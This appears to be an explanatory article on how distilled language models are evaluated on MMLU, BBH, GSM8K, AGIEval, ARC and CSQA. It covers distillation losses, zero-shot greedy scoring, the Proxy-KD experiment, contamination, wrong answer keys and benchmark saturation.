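# Evaluating distilled language models on MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, AGIEval, ARC and CSQA: what zero-shot greedy scores can and cannot show

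## Distilled models, the six benchmarks and how a score is made

Knowledge distillation trains one language model to imitate another. The stronger model, the teacher, supplies answers, and a second, usually much smaller model, the student, learns to produce similar ones. The main attraction is cost, since a student with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) runs on modest hardware. Its owner can also inspect and alter it freely, whereas companies such as OpenAI sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves.

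Developers of a student model have to show that it learned to imitate its teacher, and reading a few of its answers is a poor test. In *Orca 2*, a Microsoft project that distilled GPT-4 and ChatGPT into small open models, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) warn that students pick up a teacher's style more readily than its reasoning, so an answer can sound right and be wrong. Researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers. Six of them recur in this literature (MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, AGIEval, ARC and CSQA), and a paper typically reports one percentage for each. All six date from 2023 or earlier, but *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still uses ARC, GSM8K and MMLU.

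### The teacher's text and the teacher's probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in Meta's early Llama models. To write, it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A teacher model can therefore give a student model both the text it wrote and the probabilities it computed at each step.

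In black-box distillation the student gets only the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes down (the loss) as

L = E[ −log π_s(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer to it, π_s(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to that exact answer, and E is the average over the training examples. The loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's answers. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples, except that the teacher model generated the answers.

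White-box distillation also uses the probabilities, and sometimes other internals of the teacher. Its standard loss is

L = E[ D_KL( π_t(y | x) ‖ π_s(y | x) ) ]

where π_t stands for the teacher's probabilities and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from them. At each position it sums, over the whole vocabulary, the teacher's probability for a token times the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's figure and the student's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere.

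Suppose the teacher, halfway through a sentence, gives 60 percent to "therefore" and 35 percent to "so", and writes "therefore". The first loss rewards the student for "therefore" and treats "so" as no better than an unrelated word. The second also teaches the student that "so" was a likely alternative. The student learns more from each token this way, but the method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and in 2024 the strongest teachers were closed. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma of choosing between white-box methods, which are limited to weaker teachers, and black-box methods, which get less information from the teacher.

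### What the six benchmarks ask

MMLU is the broadest of the six benchmarks. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students collected exam-style questions from free online sources, in subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of science questions from school tests for children of about 8 to 13. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, with a Challenge Set of 2,590 questions that two simple programs had both failed. One program searched the web for a sentence matching each option, and the other measured how often the words of the question and option occur together. Papers that report "ARC" without saying which part usually mean the Challenge Set.

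CSQA, or CommonsenseQA, tests everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations. A crowd worker would see, for example, "river" with three things found at a river (a waterfall, a bridge and a valley) and write a question for which only one of the three was the correct answer. The worker then added two more wrong options. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) say a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

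BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a subset of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers contributed. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the selectors dropped any task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. They also dropped tasks with too few examples, too many subtasks, no human baseline or no simple way to score answers. The remaining tasks include puzzles about shuffled objects, Boolean expressions, sarcasm and film recommendations. AGIEval takes its questions from the American SAT and LSAT, the Chinese college entrance exam (the Gaokao), Chinese law and civil-service exams, and mathematics competitions (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, *AGIEval*, 2023).

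| Benchmark | What it asks | Answer format | Test questions | Score from guessing | Metric | How its makers first ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 options | 14,042 (the paper gives 14,079) | 25% | Accuracy | GPT-3, zero-shot and with up to 5 examples, comparing its probabilities for A, B, C and D |
| BBH | 23 tasks in logic, language and common sense | Mostly 2 to 18 options; some short free answers | 6,511 | About 25%; about 29% on the multiple-choice tasks alone | Accuracy or exact match | Large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, asked directly and with chain-of-thought prompts |
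| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | A number | 1,319 (the paper gives "1K") | Near 0 | Exact match of the final number | GPT-3 after fine-tuning on 7,500 training problems, one greedy solution each, with a calculator |
| AGIEval | Admission and qualification exams, 20 tasks in English and Chinese | Mostly options; some fill-in answers | 8,062; roughly 2,500 to 2,900 in the English subsets | About 22% on the English multiple-choice tasks | Accuracy; exact match for fill-in answers | GPT-4, ChatGPT and others, zero-shot and few-shot, with and without chain of thought, greedy |
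| ARC-Challenge | School science | 3 to 5 options, usually 4 | 1,172 | 25.02% | Accuracy, with part marks for ties | Retrieval programs and small neural networks, without prompts |
| CSQA | Everyday common sense | 5 options | 1,221 (public development set) | 20% | Accuracy | BERT and the first GPT, among others, after fine-tuning on the training questions |

Distillation papers now test models on all six benchmarks by giving them no examples, having them write an answer with greedy decoding, and scoring that answer. Only AGIEval was originally tested this way. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced MMLU, also tested GPT-3 without examples, but it took the answer letter to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability instead of having the model write an answer. GSM8K's first scores came from greedy decoding, but the models had trained on thousands of similar problems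 and had a calculator. Zero-shot greedy scores on most of these benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable with those in the original benchmark papers.

### How many questions, and which ones

Clark and colleagues report 1,172 test questions for ARC-Challenge. MMLU's paper reports 14,079, while the released files that evaluation software loads contain 14,042, a difference too small to matter. Cobbe and colleagues round GSM8K's test set to 1,000 questions, but published scores show that the actual number is 1,319. For example, the smaller Orca 2 model scored 47.23 percent, which matches 623 correct answers out of 1,319 but is impossible with 1,000 questions.

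The answers to CSQA's official test questions are not public, so researchers test models on the development set instead, the tenth of the data that Talmor and colleagues meant for tuning models. *Coarse-to-Careful* (2021) split that set at random, using 60 percent to choose a model and 40 percent to test it. A CSQA score from a later paper is therefore normally a development-set score, whether or not it is labeled as one.

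Papers differ on how many tasks BBH contains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts 23 tasks and 6,511 questions, with at most 250 drawn from each subtask. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 27 tasks and the same 6,511 questions. Both counts are right, because two of the tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in versions with three, five and seven objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) explains that one widely shared copy of the data lists these versions separately.

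*Lion* (2023), which also distilled a closed model, lists 23 BBH tasks too, but it includes only multiple-choice tasks and counts their versions separately, for a total of 5,511 questions. This leaves out a thousand questions from four tasks with free-form answers, including object counting and multi-step arithmetic. Mitra and colleagues break their results down over the same 23 multiple-choice tasks. Two tables labelled "BBH, 23 tasks" can therefore cover different questions.

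Leaving those four tasks out also changes the score expected from guessing. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that 8 of the 23 original tasks have only two possible answers, which makes the chance level high. Based on the option counts in *Lion*, random guessing would get about 29 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, or about 25 percent of all 6,511 questions if every guess on a free-form question is wrong. A student model that scores 35 percent is therefore only about 6 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, or about 10 points above chance on the full set.

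AGIEval varies more from paper to paper than the other benchmarks. More than half of it is in Chinese, and papers about English-language student models usually keep only English multiple-choice tasks. *Lion* uses algebra questions from the GRE and GMAT, English translations of the civil-service logic questions (LogiQA), the three LSAT sections, SAT mathematics and SAT English. These total 2,546 questions, but 206 of them repeat the SAT English questions without the reading passage. Mitra and colleagues use the same tasks plus the Gaokao English exam. They average the nine task scores with equal weight, so the 206 questions without their passage count as much as the 651 LogiQA questions. Chen and colleagues do not name a subset where they list their benchmarks.

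### Zero-shot, few-shot, greedy

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps a format instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples (often three or five) before the question. Both terms describe only the prompt, not the model's training data. For example, Mitra and colleagues trained Orca 2 on the training problems of GSM8K and ARC, among others, and say these benchmarks count as "in-domain, even with a zero-shot evaluation".

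A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It matters a great deal in arithmetic, because the model can use the steps it has already written to compute the next one. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 to give final answers without the steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. Researchers can ask for a chain of thought, as Zhong and colleagues did with the phrase "Let's think step by step", or show one in the examples of a few-shot prompt; *Chain of Code* (2023) notes that BBH comes with a set of such prompts. A model may also reason without being asked, since a student trained on a teacher's long explanations tends to produce long explanations. Mitra and colleagues describe their tests as "zero-shot without chain-of-thought prompting", but the answers may still contain reasoning.

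Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature setting T. To do this, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent, which is why papers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

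Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can be measured without having the model write an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using log-likelihood scoring, in which software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer. Orca 2's evaluation also measured accuracy, but the model wrote freely and a program searched the text for the option it had chosen.

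### One problem from prompt to mark

A problem in the style of GSM8K reads, "A school buys 14 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. On Monday the teachers hand out 90 pencils, and on Tuesday they hand out half of what remains. How many pencils are left?" The data file holds this text and a reference solution ending in 39.

The harness, the software that runs the benchmark, first builds the prompt. For GSM8K, Mitra and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to finish with four hash signs and the final answer, followed by the question. For a chat model, the harness also wraps the prompt in the markers that the model learned in training, such as one that opens the user's turn. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. Llama's tokenizer splits every number into digits, so the model writes 168 in three steps and can make a mistake at each one.

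Suppose the student has produced "14 × 12 = 1" and gives the digit 6 a probability of 81 percent, 5 a probability of 9 percent and everything else the remainder. Greedy decoding appends the 6, and the student's next computation starts from "14 × 12 = 16". If 5 had been more probable, the student would have had to continue from a wrong product, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that solutions which go wrong like this quickly become unrecoverable. The student repeats this step until it produces its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit the researchers set beforehand. A correct output gives 168 pencils in 14 boxes, 78 remaining after Monday and 39 as half of 78, then ends with four hash signs and 39.

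A short program then extracts the answer by finding the hash signs, taking the text after them and stripping commas and units, which leaves "39". This matches the reference answer, so the program records a 1. The harness adds up the ones and divides by the 1,319 problems in the test set, so this problem contributes about 0.08 of a percentage point to the score.

Two variations show what the score leaves out. If the student reasons correctly but ends with "so there are 39 pencils left" and no hash signs, a strict extraction rule finds no answer and records a 0, while a lenient rule that takes the last number in the text records a 1. If the student misreads the question and reports how many pencils the teachers handed out on Tuesday, it still gets a 1, because that number is also 39. Cobbe and colleagues found the same problem in their training data, where some solutions reached the right number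 by flawed reasoning and still counted as correct.

### An experiment that uses all six: Proxy-KD

Chen and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, use GPT-4 as the teacher and two generations of Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B, as the students. GPT-4 is closed, so the researchers cannot see its probabilities. Their method, Proxy-KD, tries to work around this by placing an open model between teacher and student. This proxy is Llama-2-70B in the main experiment and the smaller Llama-2-13B in a comparison. The researchers train it to behave like GPT-4, then use its probabilities in place of GPT-4's.

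The training data combine about a million GPT-4 answers from two public collections, OpenOrca and Nectar, with synthetic data that GPT-4 generated from the training sets of existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues do not name these benchmarks. They use 10 percent of the data to warm up the proxy, 45 percent to align it with GPT-4 and 45 percent to train the student.

The researchers align the proxy with GPT-4 using both the black-box loss given earlier, applied to the proxy instead of the student, and preference optimization. In preference optimization, they pair GPT-4's answer to each prompt with one the proxy has just written, and adjust the proxy to raise the probability of GPT-4's answer relative to its own. They repeat this for 16 rounds. The student then trains on the sum of the black-box loss on GPT-4's text and 100 times the white-box loss against the proxy's probabilities. Each example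 in the white-box loss also has a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger where the proxy assigns GPT-4's answer a higher probability, so the student learns most from the proxy where the proxy is a good stand-in for GPT-4.

For comparison Chen and colleagues trained the same students in other ways:

- directly on GPT-4's text, with no proxy, which they call vanilla black-box distillation;
- on the probabilities of Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open teacher, by the standard white-box loss and by two variants called MiniLLM and GKD;
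- on the aligned proxy alone, without GPT-4's text;
- through an intermediate model that had skipped the alignment, after an earlier method called TAKD.

These baselines start from the same student checkpoint and use the same prompts as Proxy-KD, which is the right way to isolate the method. They don't include the undistilled student, so the design compares kinds of distillation but does not by itself measure how much a student gained from being distilled. Proxy-KD has the highest average among the methods the researchers ran themselves. The results table also includes rows copied from other papers.

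The experimental setup describes the protocol in one sentence: every model answered zero-shot with greedy decoding. This specifies the number of examples and how each token is chosen, but not the prompt wording, the length limit, the extraction rule or the AGIEval subset. The reference given for MMLU is to a paper about a Chinese-language test modeled on it, which is almost certainly a citation error rather than a sign that the Chinese test was used.

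### Why researchers settled on this protocol

Chen and colleagues don't explain why they chose zero-shot greedy decoding, though by 2024 the choice hardly needed explaining. Part of its appeal is that it takes less computation. One pass over all six benchmarks, with AGIEval in full, requires about 32,000 answers per model. The GSM8K paper's stronger method sampled a hundred solutions to each problem and had a second model pick the best. At that rate, the same pass would require over three million answers. Few-shot prompts also add computation, because the model has to process the solved examples again with every question unless the software stores the results.

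Few-shot prompting also requires choosing examples, and each decision about them is open to dispute. Zhong and colleagues picked five at random from those of medium length. Several of the exams had no written explanations, so they had ChatGPT write them. They then found that ChatGPT had trouble following the pattern of the examples through its chat interface, and switched to a different interface for the few-shot runs. A zero-shot prompt avoids these problems. Mitra and colleagues kept their prompts plain for a related reason, to keep prompt engineering from causing differences between models.

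By 2023, leaving out solved examples seemed to lower scores only slightly. In 2020, adding them had raised GPT-3's score on MMLU from about 37.7 to 43.9 percent. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues measured smaller gains on AGIEval, from 42.9 to 44.4 percent for ChatGPT and from 56.4 to 59.2 percent for GPT-4. They suggested that training on instructions had taught newer models to understand a task without being shown examples. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits users' experience of these models.

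Greedy decoding makes scores look repeatable. It doesn't sample randomly, so there is no seed to report and no variation between runs to average out. Anyone with the same model and prompts should in principle get the same answers.

The protocol favors some models over others, though. Mitra and colleagues trained Orca 2 on data that mostly imitate zero-shot use, and in preliminary experiments they found that larger models gain more from solved examples than small ones like theirs. Zero-shot evaluation therefore tests a student model like Orca 2 under the conditions it was trained for, while a larger model may score lower than it would with examples.

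## Whether the test questions are unseen, correct and hard enough

A benchmark score reflects a student model's ability only if the model's training did not reveal the answers, the answer key is correct, and the questions suit the model's level. Zero-shot testing doesn't ensure any of these conditions, because it only restricts what goes in the prompt.

### How a student meets a benchmark during training

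A student model's training data can lift its benchmark score above what it would get on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty. The most obvious cause is contamination, in which copies of the test questions end up in the training data, often because someone posted them on a web page that a developer later collected. A student can also train on the benchmark's own training split. GSM8K, for example, comes with thousands of training problems that closely resemble the test problems. A teacher model can also write new problems in imitation of that split, as many as the developer will pay for. Training on test questions breaks the rules of machine learning, but using the training split does not, because benchmark makers publish it for that purpose.

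Student models in this literature have had plenty of exposure to benchmark material. Orca 2's developers trained it on the GSM8K and ARC training splits. They also can't rule out leakage through Llama 2, the model they started from, because they lack detailed information about its training data. Chen and colleagues don't name the benchmarks behind Proxy-KD's synthetic data, but these probably include GSM8K, since for this step they follow a paper on the mathematical abilities of seven-billion-parameter models. One of their two public sources, OpenOrca, contains GPT-written answers to prompts from FLAN, a collection that rewrites the training questions of many older benchmarks as instructions.

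Prior exposure to the test questions distorts comparisons between students in the experiment less than comparisons with outside models. The students shared a starting point and prompts, so exposure can't easily explain why one method beat another. It could explain why any of them beat a model without that exposure.

### Copies and near-copies of the test

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8 percent of MMLU questions are contaminated, based on web searches and a conservative detection rule. The share is 18.1 percent in science and mathematics subjects and 66.7 percent in the worst single subject. Some overlap was certain because MMLU's makers took their questions from free online sources, and a question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it. The paper also probed six frontier models for signs that they could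 reconstruct the questions, and found such signs for 72.5 percent of the questions. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the detection method.

Contamination can raise a small model's score above that of a much more capable one. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately overfitted GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to the tests in a benchmark collection called HELM Lite, leaving one test out of the training in each run. In most runs, GPT-2 then scored about 96 percent on MMLU and 98 percent or more on GSM8K, against 80.9 and 95.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run it scored 96.7 percent on MMLU and 0.3 percent on GSM8K, as would be expected if GSM8K was the test left out.

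Developers filter exact copies of test questions out of their training data, but reworded copies are harder to catch. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", items that look different from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found duplicates for every problem in one programming benchmark and for about three quarters of the problems in another. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

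They then measured the effect with MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. They split it in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, and tested it on the original questions of both. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate, so this was a small case of black-box distillation. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent, and rose equally on the half with no reworded copies in the training data. Accuracy on a related detective-story benchmark stayed at about 28 percent, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on it.

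A more realistic version of the experiment mixed the duplicates into ordinary training data. Each copied question had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The effect also varies a good deal by benchmark. On a set of logic puzzles, reworded copies mostly had no effect, and one kind of rewording lowered the model's score by more than 8 points.

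Spiesberger and colleagues did not run this experiment on any of the six benchmarks, so we can only guess how large the effect is on GSM8K or MMLU. Scores in their experiment also rose on questions with no copy in the training data, so deleting the contaminated questions from a test would leave much of the inflation in place. This is worrying for distillation because problems that GPT-4 writes from a benchmark's training split closely resemble these duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues more generally that distilled samples and synthetic data can point toward a test answer even after a developer has removed every exact copy.

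### A teacher that has seen the test

The contamination described so far requires test content in the student's own training data. With distillation, a student's score could also be inflated because its teacher may have trained on the test questions. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) tests whether the teacher's advantage carries over when the student trains only on other questions.

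The researchers used GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, and MMLU-Redux, a hand-checked subset of MMLU. The student was a two-layer version of BERT, a small Google model from 2018. Trained normally, it scored 25.8 percent on GPQA and 25.3 percent on MMLU-Redux, about what random guessing would score. The researchers then trained a teacher of the same size on the test questions themselves, and it scored 95 percent or more. Finally, they distilled that teacher into a fresh student, using only questions from MedMCQA, an unrelated collection of medical exam questions.

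The student never saw a test question, yet it scored 73.9 percent on GPQA and 62.3 percent on MMLU-Redux. The paper lists GPT-4o at 50.6 percent on GPQA. When the student trained on English reading-comprehension questions instead of medical ones, it still scored 69.2 percent on GPQA and 47.1 percent on MMLU-Redux. The leak persisted even in a run where the teacher's probabilities made up only a tenth of the training loss and the student scored 48.5 percent on GPQA.

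These experiments show that test answers can leak from a teacher to a student through distillation, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The teacher had memorized the test almost perfectly, and the student learned from its probabilities. It is unclear whether much would leak through a teacher's written answers alone. Mansurov and colleagues also tried Llama students with one and three billion parameters, the closest match to the models in distillation papers. The larger one scored 39.4 percent on GPQA and 47.5 percent on MMLU-Redux, but without an uncontaminated Llama student for comparison, the effect of the leak on its scores is unknown.

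Proxy-KD could have a milder form of this problem. Its student learns mainly from the probabilities of a Llama-2-70B model that was trained on GPT-4's text. If either of those models had trained on test questions, that could raise the student's scores, and Chen and colleagues couldn't tell. Mansurov and colleagues make the same point about honest researchers who use a teacher whose training data they can't inspect.

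### Tests with fresh questions

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from language models. This new set, called GSM1k, was matched to the original in number of steps and size of answers.

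The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, which the researchers tested in several ways. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.

Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. The drops were concentrated in certain model families, especially Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi models. The Phi results are relevant here because Microsoft trains Phi heavily on text written by larger models, which is similar to distillation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorized those problems.

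Frontier models did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 scored 6 percent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama-2-70B, which is over 25 times its size. Memorization had inflated Phi-2's score, but most of the score reflected real ability. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the frontier result: stronger models may reason well enough that seeing the test hardly matters, or their developers may filter the training data more carefully. They lean toward the first because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and a company would be unlikely to filter the data for only one of its models.

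GSM1k was private at first, but its makers committed to releasing it by June 2025 at the latest, so newer students may have trained on it. GSM1k also can't detect whether a student has practiced on similar problems. A student trained on hundreds of thousands of GSM8K-style problems will do well on both tests, because GSM1k imitates GSM8K's style.

### Practice on the task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied exactly this kind of practice. They took 56 base models (models before any instruction training) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to mix instructions and exam-style questions into their main training data. The researchers fitted each model's accuracy A with

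A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where C is the computation spent on training, c is the point below which models only guess, r is the score from guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. On MMLU the lead was 7.3 points, and on GSM8K it was 19.1.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections, mostly written by language models. After this training, the newer models led by 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. The researchers also produced the lead artificially by training copies of the older models on such questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than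 the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, and further training of both groups erased the difference.

An experiment with ARC's Challenge Set helps to distinguish the effects of practice from those of contamination. The usual way of scoring base models on ARC compares the probabilities of the different answer texts without showing the models the list of options. Scored this way, newer models led older ones by 0.1 points. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the lead rose to 12.0 points, and it fell to 1.4 after both groups had equal practice. A model that had memorized ARC's answers should have had an advantage in either format. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, a skill largely separate from knowledge of science.

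| Benchmark and format | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, options listed | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, options not listed | 0.1 points | – |
| ARC-Challenge, options listed | 12.0 points | 1.4 |

The lead's disappearance after the extra training doesn't show that the models were equally good before it. The newer models may have been better at arithmetic, and training on 600,000 problems may have brought the others up to their level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't treat such practice as cheating. They compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and they propose giving every model the same practice.

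A student that trains on a million GPT-4 answers gets a great deal of practice in reading exam questions and setting out solutions, which the undistilled student lacks. The difference between their scores therefore combines what the student learned from the teacher with what it would have learned from any set of exercises. To separate the two, a researcher could fine-tune the undistilled student on the same benchmark training questions and their published solutions, without using the teacher, and measure how much better the distilled student does than this model. This comparison may be more necessary with zero-shot prompts, which lack the five solved examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put in their MMLU and GSM8K prompts. Those examples give an unpracticed model some help with the format.

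### Wrong answer keys

Some of the reference answers are wrong. Even simple arithmetic problems are hard to write with reliable answers. To make GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues began with 2,108 problems and had a second person solve each one without seeing the intended answer. They threw out every problem on which the two answers differed, and only 1,419 got past that stage. They also noticed a few problems in GSM8K whose listed answers are probably wrong.

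The effect on a score is easy to work out for a four-option test. Suppose a share e of the questions has the wrong option marked as correct. A model knows the true answer with probability a and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options. Its expected score is

(1 − e) · a + e · (1 − a) / 3

A perfect model scores 1 − e, so if 5 percent of the key is wrong, no model can exceed 95 percent without matching some of the key's errors. The formula also multiplies the difference between any two models' scores by 1 − 4e/3. Two students that would score 50 and 54 percent with a correct key would therefore be 3.7 points apart instead of 4. This hardly matters for students in the middle of the range.

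Errors in the answer key matter a lot for models near the top, where they can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 99 percent of the questions correctly and another answers 97 percent correctly. If 5 percent of the key is wrong, they score about 94.1 and 92.2. If the weaker model was trained on the test and memorized half of the key's wrong answers, its score rises to about 94.7, and it comes out ahead because it repeats the key's mistakes. Corrected versions exist for two of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Redux for part of MMLU and GSM8K-Platinum for GSM8K, and are better for comparing strong teachers.

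### Too easy for the teacher

Strong models have scored near the maximum on several of these tests for some time. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 92 percent on GSM8K and 93 percent on ARC. According to Zhang and colleagues, the top models' reported scores on GSM8K were above 95 percent by June 2024. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores no longer reliably differ. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test data private made little difference.

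Their measure of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the expected chance error in that gap. Values near 1 indicate a saturated benchmark. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, which treats GSM8K's 1,319 problems as if there were about 36. If the top GSM8K score is 97 percent and the fifth is 95, the index is 0.83, which they call high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.001, which they call very low. This choice has little effect on the ranking of benchmarks but can change the label on any one of them, so the full test may still be able to separate two models on a benchmark labelled "saturated".

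A test that is too easy to measure differences between teacher models may still be hard enough for their students. Chen and colleagues trained eleven students with seven billion parameters from two base models, using various methods. The table compares the range of their scores with the score from guessing and the scores of two stronger models: GPT-4, whose figures come from other papers, and the Llama-2-70B proxy after its alignment with GPT-4.

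| Benchmark | Guessing | Eleven students | Aligned proxy | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | about 22 | 25.2 to 36.6 | 49.1 | 56.4 |
| ARC | 25 | 62.2 to 71.1 | 87.7 | 93.3 |
| BBH | 25 to 29 | 35.7 to 53.4 | 66.0 | 88.0 |
| CSQA | 20 | 73.0 to 76.0 | 82.2 | – |
| GSM8K | near 0 | 37.4 to 53.1 | 78.2 | 92.0 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39.1 to 51.4 | 68.6 | 86.4 |

On most rows the students have ample room to improve. The CSQA scores are unusual because models from two generations of Llama, trained by very different methods, all score within about 3 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, their term for scores that cluster well below the ceiling. When one variant of the method scored oddly well on CSQA, Chen and colleagues attributed it to the simplicity of the task, but that doesn't explain why students stop at 75 percent when the proxy reaches 82. CSQA does almost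 nothing to distinguish these methods, though it counts for a sixth of their average.

When a test is too easy for scores to separate strong models, their written answers may still show differences between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on questions, including some from ARC, that the strongest earlier models all got right. A language model acting as judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using saturated scores alone. The method was less reliable in science and mathematics, where it failed to beat that baseline in four of ten periods. Judges from late 2024 also underrated the first reasoning models. Judges could overrate distilled models, because these learn to write like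 a stronger model before they learn to reason like one.

When strong teachers score too close together on MMLU or BBH, the usual remedy is a harder successor, such as MMLU-Pro or BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which spreads their scores out again. But a harder test can make small students more difficult to tell apart, because a student that barely beats guessing on the old test is unlikely to do well on the new one.

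### Too hard for the student

On AGIEval, two of the eleven students scored 25.2 and 25.7 percent, only a few points above guessing. We can learn very little about distillation from scores this low, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) gives a clear example of how misleading they can be.

They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens, once without a teacher and once with each of 24 teachers. The undistilled student scored 25.4 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 18.9 percent on CSQA, where guessing gives 20. The distilled students scored between 25.1 and 27.1 percent on MMLU and between 18.4 and 22.3 percent on CSQA, so they also did about as well as guessing.

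Lu and Liu report improvement as a percentage of the undistilled student's score, so the rise from 18.9 to 22.3 on CSQA becomes a gain of 17.7 percent. This is the best of 24 results, and the new score is 2.3 points above guessing. The teacher used for this result scored 19.3 percent on CSQA, slightly below guessing, so it had no skill on this test to pass on to the student. Lu and Liu still include the gain in the average over 15 benchmarks that they use to compare teachers. This teacher's average gain is 4.3 percent, and more than a quarter of that comes from CSQA.

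The fit by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explains why these models stayed near guessing on MMLU. In their data, models that haven't practiced on multiple-choice questions beat guessing only after about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. By their rule of thumb (six times the parameters times the training tokens), Lu and Liu's student used about 5 × 10²⁰, roughly 1/25 of that. Even the largest teacher, with eight billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, barely reached the threshold. Practice on 64,000 multiple-choice questions lowered the threshold to about 5.6 × 10²⁰, which suggests that the low scores are partly due to the question format rather than missing knowledge.

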